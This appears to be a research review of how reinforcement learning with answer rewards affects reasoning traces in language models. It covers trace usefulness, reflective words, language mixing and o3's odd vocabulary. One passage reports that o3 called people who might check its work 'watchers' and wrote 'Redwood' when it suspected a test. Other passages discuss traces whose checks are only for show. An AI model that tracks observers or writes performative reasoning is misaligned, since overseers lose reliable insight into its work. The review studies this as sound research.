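Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2-3B, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can score. Before this training, all four models could follow instructions but had not learned to write long traces. Each task had 20,000 training examples, and traces could be up to 1,024 tokens long. The reward depended on the answer.

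In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. SR fell on 17. Training therefore did not make traces emptier in general, but it did not reliably improve them either. Tasks that started with higher scores tended to end with higher scores (rank correlation 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR). On a task that required a series of changes to a grid of numbers, one trace listed the changes in order but did not show the grid after any of them.

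The researchers then trained the same model to answer directly, without a trace. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, direct answering was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, the model trained with a trace was 18 points more accurate. This supports the view that the model does not need traces that score low on both measures.

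Better accuracy did not guarantee better traces. Accuracy gains correlated with gains in SR (0.57) but not significantly with gains in CIR. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63% of the other tasks.

The study does not describe a separate reward for tags, so it cannot show whether such a reward makes traces emptier. It does show that an accuracy reward fails to prevent traces that the model ignores. A tag reward would probably not help, because it cannot favour a trace that the model uses over one that it ignores.

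### Worked examples and a joint reward

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they chose eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near zero, and asked a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to write solutions as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter model on these solutions, without the final answers, and then trained it with the usual reward.

| Worked examples | CIR after training | SR after training |
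|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 0.3 without examples and reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63 with the larger sets. Even two examples clearly changed the traces, which suggests the model had partly lacked a pattern to follow.

The second remedy needs no examples. It adds one of the measures to the reward:

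$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \alpha \cdot \text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{answer}} + \beta \cdot \text{CIR}$$

To save computation, the researchers calculated CIR at ten points in each trace instead of at every token. A reward weight of 1.0 worked best for both CIR and SR. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other, and final accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. Three further runs with the CIR reward gave similar accuracy, although ordinary training improved faster at first. The researchers could not repeat the SR runs because of the cost of calling the verifier.

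A model could raise SR by copying the question into its trace. To check for this, Yu and colleagues also used a stricter version of SR that removes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. The traces contained more concrete steps and calculations, but many of the steps were wrong. In one published example, a model trained with the SR reward had to find the minimum number of swaps needed to make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It calculated that two options needed ten swaps each, then concluded that the minimum was −1.

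In *CRoS*, a different research group (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both rewards on Google's Gemma-3-4B. They trained it on two puzzle tasks and tested it on those tasks and five others. Every trained model also received a format reward of 0.2 for producing a single non-empty reasoning block followed by a single answer block.

| Reward added to accuracy and format | Accuracy on training tasks | Accuracy on five new tasks |
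|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.0% | 37.0% |
| None | 34.5% | 41.8% |
| CIR | 32.5% | 34.2% |
| SR | 31.0% | 43.8% |
| CRoS | 34.5% | 46.8% |

After training with the CIR reward, the model did worse on new tasks than before. *CRoS* argues that cutting a trace also removes information, so the reward can favour traces that are merely sensitive to that loss of information. It reports that rewards of this kind led to less informative traces and less self-correction. One reason may be that the CIR formula lowers the score when a trace checks an answer that is already settled.

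Their alternative, CRoS, shuffles the lines of the trace and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. Among correct outputs, those most sensitive to order receive the highest reward. Shuffling keeps the content of each line, but the method probably undervalues traces whose steps can go in any order, such as separate checks of four options. The new tasks contained only 500 problems in total, so the 3-point lead of CRoS over SR could be chance, though the 7.6-point loss with CIR is less likely to be.

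### Where the words of reflection come from

Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" make a trace look careful. DeepSeek had three experts choose ten words that signal reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". During R1-Zero's training, the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1* treats this as a sign that the model was learning new forms of reflection.

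Longer traces may account for much of the rise in reflective words. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, ran R1-Zero and its base model on the same 500 mathematics questions. Correct responses averaged 4,965 characters for R1-Zero and 621 for the base model. *DeepSeek-R1* does not give a rate per thousand words, so reflective words may not have become more frequent relative to length. The spike in "wait" also came at about the time DeepSeek doubled the maximum output length, at step 8,200. In most of the Qwen2.5 models that Zeng and colleagues trained, responses grew longer without a rise in self-reflection.

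The base model already wrote such phrases. Liu and colleagues found "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." in one of its answers. The wording also varied by model family. Qwen2.5 models often wrote "double-check" and "re-evaluate", while Llama models more often wrote "think again". Liu and colleagues suspect that this variation comes from differences in pretraining data.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of many open models. In 18 reinforcement-learning runs on base models that almost never used the word, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per thousand tokens. When developers fine-tuned such base models on reasoning traces, 13 of 14 began using it. In OLMo-3, a model with openly released training stages, the rate rose from about 0.04 after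 pretraining to 4.03 after a later stage whose data included reasoning traces.

Reinforcement learning can still amplify or remove the habit. It raised OLMo-3's rate from 4.9 to 12.4. In another experiment, Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 traces full of "Wait," and then trained it with GRPO. The rate fell from 7.52 to zero while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, so this model did not need the word to improve at mathematics.

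The prompt template also supplies part of the trace's format. The version of DeepSeek's template that Liu and colleagues used ends with the opening reasoning tag, so the model only has to close the block. A template can also make a model score below its ability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests with no template, 26.5% with Qwen's own and 0.0% with DeepSeek's. When Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version with each of these prompts, all three runs could reach about 40% given suitable questions. With the poorly matched templates, part of the gain therefore came from regaining ability the model already had, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* also found.

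### Whether reflection corrects anything

Several studies suggest that these phrases seldom mark a useful change in the reasoning. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined more than a million traces from Qwen2.5 and Llama models during GRPO training. GPT-4o labelled only about 6.3% of the traces as changing strategy partway through, and those traces were usually less accurate than the rest. This does not show that changing strategy lowers accuracy, because a model is more likely to change strategy on problems that are hard for it.

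Liu and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing responses to the same question. For each question on which R1-Zero had shown some self-reflection, they sampled 100 responses and separated those with reflection from those without. In nearly half of the comparisons, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses truncation to find the point at which the trace so far is enough to produce the final answer. The text after that point often includes steps that challenge or recheck the answer, but these have little or no influence on the result. This is consistent with checks that are only for show, but also with genuine checks that find no error, since those leave the answer unchanged too. Truncation cannot distinguish the two. A better test is to plant an error and see whether the model reacts.

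Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 the start of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences.

| | After an error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

The word "wait" carries information about errors, and it carried more after training. But the trained model also wrote it after a quarter of the correct openings, so a reader who treats every "wait" as a sign of an error will raise many false alarms. How much weight the word deserves also differs between models, and even between stages of the same model.

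Writing "Wait" can also help a model recover from a mistake. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave pretrained models faulty solutions to school mathematics problems with "Wait," added at the end. When a model then reflected explicitly, its accuracy rose to about the level reached when the added text admitted a mistake outright. Models that did not reflect explicitly did no better than without the cue. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that prompting models to reconsider when uncertain raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 8.41 points.

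*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025), however, proposes blocking words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" because they can lead a model into repeated, unnecessary checking.

Language models used to label reflection can also mislead researchers. Kou and colleagues had experts judge whether 60 sentences from OLMo-3 were real revisions. By the experts' labels, the share of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% over training. By one language model's labels, it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, while a second model's labels showed a rise, as the experts' did.

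### Harder problems

One reply to these worries is that a model needs its written reasoning to solve hard problems because, as Korbak and colleagues argue, the trace serves as working memory. If so, empty reasoning should be most common on easy problems, where it matters least.

Jia and Mu found evidence for this. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of the trace, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. They tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The table shows how often each model then gave a wrong answer.

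| Test | Gemma | Llama | R1-trained Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU (subject knowledge) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma's original accuracy on these tests was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it followed the altered text more often on the tests where it was less accurate. The type of alteration was not the main cause. Changing numbers led to errors in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K but in 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task. The BIG-Bench Hard figure is probably too high, because human reviewers of a random sample put it at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels, though the order of the three tests stayed the same.

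A low rate does not always mean that the text is decorative, because a model that notices the planted error and corrects it also ends with the right answer. This may explain the low figures for the R1-trained model. Jia and Mu could not reliably tell whether the model had corrected the error or ignored it. The judge classed between 4.0% and 89.2% of these continuations as ignoring the error, depending on how its instructions were worded.

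*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports truncation tests on 56 pairings of models and benchmarks. Late steps were padding on tasks where the model reached its answer early, but on tasks where it was still computing the answer, cutting them removed part of that computation.

Difficulty alone is not enough, because the model must also be able to write steps that help. On Yu and colleagues' eight weak tasks, the model without worked examples was right only about 30% of the time, yet CIR was about 0.05. Difficulty also depends on the model, so a better model may not need its trace on a task where a weaker one did.

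Results on the hardest level of the MATH dataset supported the reply more strongly. Ordinary training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Yu and colleagues illustrate the improvement with a question about the area between two V-shaped lines. The final trace is longer and more detailed than the original, and it reaches the correct area, 4.5, by calculating the area of a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5. The region is actually a square with diagonals of 3, which happens to have the same area, so the accuracy reward counts the output as fully correct.

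## Mixed languages and unusual wording

An accuracy reward checks only the final answer, so it accepts a correct answer even when the reasoning is wrong or in another language. Adding a reward for using the required tags does not change this. If a model solves problems more reliably when it switches languages, training with these two rewards will make it switch more often.

### How an answer reward can select a language

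Suppose a model receives a problem in Ukrainian and writes 16 outputs, all with the required tags. Three of the twelve that reason in Ukrainian are correct, as are three of the four that switch to English. Every output earns the same tag reward, so it doesn't affect the advantages. GRPO gives each correct output an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77, which averages to +0.77 for the English outputs and −0.26 for the Ukrainian ones. The update also raises the probability of the words that begin the switch to English, so later groups will probably contain more English.

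English may not be why those outputs were correct. They may also have used a better method, or the pattern in that group may have been chance. GRPO reinforces the switch in either case.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma model on science questions labelled A or B. When the model reasoned in Chinese, it answered B questions correctly and refused A questions. When it reasoned in English, it did the reverse. They then ran GRPO on B questions alone, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. In 200 steps, the share of B questions on which the model reasoned in Chinese rose from 42% to 97%. On A questions it rose from 40% to 95%, and accuracy fell from 55% to 11% because the model had learned to refuse those questions in Chinese. The experiment shows that an answer reward can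 change the language of the whole trace, even on questions where the change lowers accuracy. It cannot show how common such links between language and correct answers are, because the researchers created this one deliberately.

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports a similar process in models without this preparation. Three small models were trained on school mathematics problems translated into five languages, with rewards only for correct answers. In the Ukrainian run, the share of Ukrainian words in Llama-3.2-3B's outputs fell from 83% to 0.3%, while accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.9%. Both changes occurred mainly between steps 100 and 250. In *Think Natively* (2025), a model trained without a reward for matching the question's language likewise gained accuracy but answered every question in English.

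*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* calls the drift universal, but its results vary. OLMo2-1B, a mainly English model, largely abandoned the target language in all five runs, while eight of the ten runs with Llama and Qwen models kept at least 82% of their words in it. The two exceptions, Llama in Ukrainian and Qwen in Thai, each had the largest accuracy gain of any run with that model. Qwen stayed in Ukrainian and Llama stayed in Thai, so the language alone does not decide the outcome. How much a particular model gains by leaving the language seems to matter more.

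Training on harder problems can make a model switch to English. After 2,000 steps on Korean school mathematics, Qwen's outputs on the same kind of problem were still 94% Korean. When the researchers added harder problems to the training data, the figure fell to 14.5%. Accuracy on the Korean version of MATH-500 was 46.7% with the harder problems and 27.1% without, though some of that difference must come from the extra practice rather than the switch to English.

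The randomness of sampling also affects the language of the trace, because GRPO can only reinforce an English trace if the model writes one. In the Ukrainian run, sampling slightly less randomly during training kept about 81% of the words in Ukrainian but lowered accuracy by five or six points.

This may explain a counterexample. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, first fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek when the question was in Greek, which the original model had never done in 1,000 attempts. They then ran GRPO with rewards for correct answers, the requested answer line and finishing within the token limit, but no reward for language. The share of traces that were at least 90% Greek was 98.0% before GRPO and 98.2% after.

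If 2% of outputs switch out of Greek, only about 15% of groups of eight contain one that does, so GRPO has few such outputs to select. The training was also short, at 16,000 outputs, and adjusted only a small set of added weights. Kirouane and Petrocheilos therefore limit their conclusion to training on this scale.

### Counting switches

The studies above mostly concern models that abandon one language for another. A trace that moves back and forth is harder to measure, especially in mathematics, where a Chinese sentence can contain Latin letters without containing any English. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, count switches between Chinese and English with a short program:

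1. It removes mathematical expressions, digits, operators and Greek letters.
2. It finds unbroken runs of Chinese characters and of Latin letters.
3. It discards single letters, common variable names, functions such as "sin", and short capitalised labels such as "ABC" for a triangle.
4. It records a switch wherever a Chinese run is next to an English one.

One English word inside a Chinese sentence counts as two switches, one in each direction, and so does a mathematician's name in Latin letters.

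Li and colleagues applied the program to models at different stages of training, using MATH-500 in Chinese and English. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. The table gives their results for Chinese prompts.

| Model | Main training after pretraining | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens in another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
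| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Instruction tuning | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR and fine-tuning | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

On English prompts, these models switched languages on at most 0.6% of problems, the rate for QwQ-32B-Preview. Almost all the switching was therefore from Chinese into English.

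Instruction tuning appears to suppress language mixing, probably because people write and prefer answers in one language. Most of the RLVR models mix languages more. A longer trace has more chances to switch, but length explains only part of the difference. QwQ-32B-Preview switched about once every 217 tokens, compared with once every 668 for the base model.

The comparison still cannot isolate RLVR as the cause, because developers put these models through several kinds of training. QwQ-32B also mixes languages far less than its preview version, and Li and colleagues suspect that Alibaba added some control on language between the two. They call their claim about RLVR preliminary.

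When the preview model mixed languages in its traces, it most often put a short English phrase into a Chinese sentence. For example, it wrote that a division becomes "undefined", a word that takes one token in English and two in either of the usual Chinese translations. It used English for technical terms such as "polynomial long division", and for stock phrases such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer". Sometimes it changed language completely when it got stuck, though it often failed to solve the problem in the new language too.

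A Chinese student might have no trouble with the English stock phrase "Final Answer", but a page of English after a failed attempt would be unreadable to anyone who reads only Chinese. Counting language switches gives the stock phrase more weight, because a change to English that lasts until the end of the trace counts as only one switch.

### The disagreement about R1-Zero

DeepSeek reported language mixing in R1-Zero and trained R1 to avoid it. In the table, however, R1-Zero switched languages on 10.9% of Chinese problems and R1 on 27.1%. Li and colleagues suggest that greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word, may explain the conflict with DeepSeek's report. If a switch usually begins with an unlikely word, greedy decoding won't produce many of the switches that users see.

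The ranking also depends on the measure. R1-Zero switched languages less often than R1, but a larger share of its text was in the other language, 0.82% compared with 0.38%. Its passages in the other language must therefore have been longer, which is arguably worse for a reader than scattered English terms. DeepSeek's description also was not limited to Chinese mathematics problems. The published figures do not settle which model mixes languages more in ordinary use. A fair test would sample both models at normal randomness on the same varied prompts.

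### Mixing over the course of training

Li and colleagues examined successive checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to see how language mixing develops. The model had learned from R1's outputs before its developers trained it with GRPO. The prompts were in English. The scores below are average rewards.

| Training step | Responses with a switch | Score with a switch | Score without |
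|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | None left |

The selection account predicts this. Mixed responses scored higher early on, GRPO reinforced them, and eventually all responses were mixed. The paper states that mixed responses scored higher "consistently", but single-language responses scored higher at step 1,200, and mixing kept increasing afterwards. By then the tendency to mix languages may have been strong enough to grow without a scoring advantage.

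The evidence is also limited. The percentages are consistent with samples of 64 responses, which would mean that only nine responses at step 1,200 were in one language. The starting rate of 25% is hard to reconcile with the main results, in which R1 and two larger models trained on its outputs never switched languages on English prompts. There was no comparison run with a different reward, so the checkpoints cannot show whether a format rule contributed.

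### Whether mixing helps

If mixing languages helps a model reason, suppressing it should hurt performance. Li and colleagues tested this by blocking all English tokens while QwQ-32B-Preview answered Chinese prompts. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell 5.6 points from 90.6%. A drop this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0017).

On 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance examination, the model instead did better when restricted to Chinese. Li and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which probably contained such questions mainly in Chinese. If they are right, the model generally tended to switch to English, even on questions it handled better in Chinese.

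Blocking tokens is a crude intervention because a model that has learned to write "Final Answer" before its result must find another way to finish. Some of the 5.6 points may reflect that disruption rather than a loss of reasoning ability, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint itself may lower performance. The Gaokao result shows that blocking does not always cause this harm, but it does not measure the harm on MATH-500.

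They also tested individual language switches by generating the rest of the solution from each chosen position twice, once with a switch and once without, and comparing the answers. Some of these were positions where the model had not switched but could easily have done so. Across the 2,670 labelled positions in the Gaokao data, switching turned a wrong answer into a right one in 14% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 10%. In the other 76%, it did not affect whether the answer was right.

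Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a small network that reads the model's internal activity, to predict which switches would help. During generation, the probe blocked switches it predicted would be harmful and forced ones it predicted would help. Accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH-500 and 2.92 on the Gaokao questions, averaged over five splits of the data. The Gaokao gain is fairly uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2.12. Holding the model to Chinese had improved its accuracy on the Gaokao questions, yet about two-thirds of the interventions there pushed it towards English, so a well-timed English phrase can apparently help even where the model does better in Chinese.

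The paper's results show that some language switches help, and that a method that can recognise them improves the model. They do not fully support its conclusion that mixing is a strategic behaviour rather than a random by-product of training on two languages. Most switches changed nothing, the model's own choices left room for improvement, and its mixing lowered accuracy on one of the two main tests. If GRPO had refined mixing for its usefulness, the results would presumably be better. A general lean towards English that helps often enough to persist fits the figures at least as well.

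### Scripts and internal representations

A study of more languages supports a general tendency. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, covered 15 languages and about a dozen reasoning models, including R1 and models trained on its outputs. They identified the language of each line in a trace and calculated the entropy of the mixture, which is zero when every line is in the same language and rises as the lines are spread more evenly over several. This method can fail on lines that combine two languages, so it is better at finding long foreign passages than single borrowed words.

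Language mixing was most common when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese. For example, an R1-trained Llama model with 70 billion parameters answered Arabic prompts with traces that combined Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese. The final answers stayed closer to the language of the prompt. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training that usually scores the answer and leaves the reasoning unconstrained.

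Entropy increased with task difficulty. In the same Llama model, it went from 0.11 on elementary mathematics to 0.39 on college mathematics. It was also higher in the sciences than in the humanities, though some of that gap may be because lines full of symbols are harder to assign to a language.

The study also suggests that RLVR is not the only source of mixing. The smaller R1 models were trained to imitate R1's outputs, without reinforcement learning of their own. Averaged over six languages, entropy was 0.07 in the original Llama model and 0.23 after training on R1's outputs. Entropy also rose in two Qwen models, from 0.10 to 0.18 and from 0.17 to 0.26. Mixing can thus pass from one model to another through training data, so a developer who finds it after reinforcement learning should check the model's earlier training examples before attributing the mixing to the reward.

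Wang and colleagues next forced three models to reason in a chosen script, such as Latin letters or Chinese characters, on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. For Hindi prompts, reasoning in Latin letters raised accuracy by 44% to 115% compared with unconstrained reasoning. Arabic and Japanese prompts also benefited from Latin or Chinese script, and for all three languages the native script gave the worst results. English, French and Chinese prompts did best in their own scripts.

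These gains came from replacing one script with another, which let the model use a language it reasons well in. Allowing both Latin and Chinese script was no better than allowing only one, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that alternating between languages is useful in itself.

Training can narrow the performance gap between reasoning in English and reasoning in the user's language. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters to reason either in English or in the language of the question. On languages seen in training, reasoning in English scored higher by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. The difference was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, German, Chinese or Japanese. An accuracy reward therefore gives a model less incentive to favour English if it has already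 learned to reason well in the user's language.

Wang and colleagues looked for an internal cause using the logit lens, a technique that converts the activity in an intermediate layer of the network to words as though that layer were the final one. With Hindi prompts, the intermediate layers of the 70-billion-parameter model mostly yielded words in Latin letters, and Hindi script appeared only in the last few layers. As the puzzles became harder, Latin script became more common both inside the model and in its traces. Across seven difficulty levels, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.72 to nearly 1 for Arabic and Hindi prompts in three models.

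These correlations rest on seven points each, and difficulty could drive both quantities. Some agreement is also unavoidable, because the later layers have to produce the words that the model writes. Still, the result suggests a possible drawback to keeping traces in the user's language. If a model works internally in something closer to English, a trace that slips into English may be closer to that work than one written entirely in Hindi. The study does not test this, because the script of a trace does not show whether its content describes what led to the answer.

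### Odd vocabulary in o3

A trace written entirely in English can still be hard to follow. In 2025, researchers who examined traces from OpenAI's reasoning model o3 found ordinary words in places where they made no obvious sense. Common examples were "disclaim", "illusions", "overshadow", "vantage" and "marinade". On a chemistry question, the model wrote "But vantage illusions parted" in the middle of an otherwise relevant analysis. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text.

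All of these are English words, so a program that measures the share of English would give such a trace the highest score, and the program that counts switches between languages would find none. Detecting the problem requires a reader or a comparison of word frequencies with normal text.

Some of the strange wording has a meaning that readers can learn. The model wrote "watchers" for people who might check its work, and often used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, when it suspected a test. Like a small team's jargon, these words confuse newcomers but still carry information. Elsewhere the model repeated the same few words many times before returning to the problem, and it is difficult to see how this repetition could contribute to the answer.

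One tester gave o3 a string of odd words that it often uses in its reasoning and asked it to work out what the string meant. o3 tried turning the word lengths into letters and looking for anagrams, then began repeating the string, but it never connected the string to its own use of these words. This suggests that the words have no fixed meaning that the model can report. The test is weak, however, because a model may use a word in its reasoning in a way that it cannot recover when the word appears in a prompt.

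OpenAI has also released a few traces from a version of o3 trained with reinforcement learning for capability but without safety training. Unusual terms were already common in them, but long repetitive strings were much rarer. If these traces are typical, the terms came from the capability training and the worst repetition came from the later safety training. Either way, there is no sign that a tag or answer-slot rule directly rewarded the unusual terms.

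Similar words appear in published excerpts from GPT-5. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens in OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Many of these foreign words made sense in context, and they were more common when the reasoning had become repetitive.

### Drift by default or a result of training choices

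Researchers disagree about what o3 implies for other models. Some of those who studied its traces argue that reinforcement learning that scores only the result will, by default, move a model away from plain language. They expect words to take on private meanings and sentences to shrink into shorthand, like notes a person writes only for themselves, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the text is intelligible. They do not expect the model to invent a new language from nothing.

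The best evidence cited is the early o3 traces, which contained the odd terms before safety training. R1-Zero's hard-to-read traces are another example. Meta has reported something similar from training a coding model. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer at first, but it could increase later when a few gibberish outputs happened to succeed, especially on long software tasks. This is the same process as in the Ukrainian example, except that the reward reinforces gibberish instead of English.

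The other side accepts that training can reinforce strange text but denies that o3 is typical. Its best evidence is that reasoning models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other companies write traces much closer to ordinary English, and some of these models are more capable than o3. If more training or better reasoning naturally produced odd vocabulary, it should have grown with capability across companies. On this view, o3's language came from a poor starting point or a flaw in its training, and later OpenAI models may have picked it up by learning from o3's traces. OpenAI has not published enough about its training data to confirm that later models learned from those traces.

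Some apparent shorthand also looks more like an imitation of hurried human notes than a code invented to save tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose developer penalised length, drops verbs and spaces late in long traces, but its shorthand does not always save tokens. In one puzzle about animals, the model shortened "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one. A passage of its shorthand took 92 tokens, while the same passage with the words written out took 89. One published trace contains a Chinese phrase with the wrong character for the sound "dào", a mistake people make when typing Chinese phonetically.

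A readable trace is weak evidence for either side of the debate over whether outcome training makes traces less readable, because a developer may have trained the model to write readably. Anthropic has said that it applied reinforcement learning directly to the traces of earlier Claude models and stopped with Claude 4.5. The newer models' traces remained readable, but those models had first learned from the older models' traces. People who expect drift attribute the readability to the earlier training, while their opponents take it as proof that a model that starts out writing readably can continue to do so through outcome training.

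The legibility of R1's traces is also disputed. One study reported illegible passages in them, and critics replied that badly configured servers can make the model produce random words in its answers as well as its reasoning. The study had already excluded some of the suspect servers and still found such passages. It also graded R1-Zero as only slightly less legible than R1, which is hard to reconcile with the view that DeepSeek's later fine-tuning made unreadable reasoning readable.

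The controlled experiments suggest that training can amplify whatever a model already writes, but that the direction of change depends on the starting point and on what happens to accompany success. Answer rewards moved traces away from Ukrainian where English worked better, but left Greek in place where nearly every trace already used it. In experiments by Kou and colleagues, reinforcement learning made the word "wait" much more frequent in one model and eliminated it in another. It is reasonable to expect the same pattern for odd vocabulary.

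This does not rule out drift in longer runs. The controlled experiments were short and mostly used small models, while o3 was trained at a scale that outside researchers cannot repeat. For a more decisive test, a developer would start from a model with clear traces, train it at length on outcomes alone, and publish random samples from every stage. The developer would also have to keep text from earlier reasoning models out of the pretraining data, which is increasingly difficult.

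### The missing comparison

None of these studies varies only the format reward and measures its effect on language mixing. The closest evidence comes from *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, in which models shifted to English when the reward depended on correctness alone, so a format reward is not necessary for the effect. It is unknown whether adding one would speed up or slow down the shift.

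Kirouane and Petrocheilos rightly changed the reward while keeping the data, number of steps and random seed the same. But all three of their runs with a real reward included a term for the answer line, and the fourth used random numbers as the reward. Dobler and colleagues used a format bonus and a language reward in every run. They gave both only for correct answers, because in early trials some models had collapsed or had learned the format at the expense of the task in languages with little training data. This is a hint that format and language can interact, but they do not report how legible those traces were.

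Researchers have yet to train the same base model with and without a tag reward and compare the results. The base model would need to switch languages sometimes before training, since otherwise there would be no switching to reinforce. They would sample traces from both runs at a normal sampling temperature, count the switches, and measure the length of each foreign-language passage.

The two runs can come out differently even though a tag rule ignores language. Suppose all 16 outputs to a hard problem are wrong. Four of them switch languages, and two of those run out of space before the closing tag. Only one of the other twelve runs out of space. With a tag reward of 1, the outputs that switch languages get an average advantage of −0.80 and the others get +0.27. The tag rule would then discourage mixing because a stuck model both changes language and writes too much. The rule would encourage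 mixing if switching made traces shorter.

Such a test might need fewer repetitions than an accuracy test. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated one of their fine-tuning runs with three random seeds, average accuracy varied by 7.7 points, but the typical trace was entirely in Greek with each seed.

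## Rewards for staying in one language

If an accuracy reward can push a model out of the user's language, the obvious remedy is to reward the language as well. DeepSeek did this when it trained R1. *DeepSeek-R1* defines the language-consistency reward as the share of words in the trace that are in the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of target-language words in the trace}}{\text{number of words in the trace}}$$

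A 2,000-word trace with 100 words in another language scores 0.95. DeepSeek added this score directly to the rest of the reward for both reasoning and general tasks.

To test the reward, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without it. This small model had learned from the same kind of readable example traces as R1, yet it also began to mix languages during reinforcement learning. Its language consistency gradually decayed without the reward but stayed stable throughout training with it. Mathematics scores were comparable, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people prefer traces they can read.

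This comparison, of a kind missing for tag rewards, is good evidence that the reward prevents the drift. However, it covers only one small model, and DeepSeek measured only which language the traces were in, so it is unknown whether they also became easier to follow in other ways.

### The price of a small lapse

GRPO can penalize a 0.05 drop in the language score as heavily as a wrong answer, because it divides reward differences by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four outputs are all correct and score 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.95 for language. Their accuracy rewards are equal and cancel out. The mean language score is 0.9875 and the standard deviation is about 0.022, so the first three outputs each get an advantage of +0.58 and the last gets −1.73. If all four had the same language score but one answer were wrong, the wrong answer would also get −1.73.

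The lapse matters much less when some answers are correct and others are wrong. If two of the four outputs are correct, and one of those scores 0.95 for language, the advantages are +1.05, +0.95, −1.00 and −1.00. The language reward therefore has most influence on questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. When every answer is wrong, it reinforces the ones that stay in the target language.

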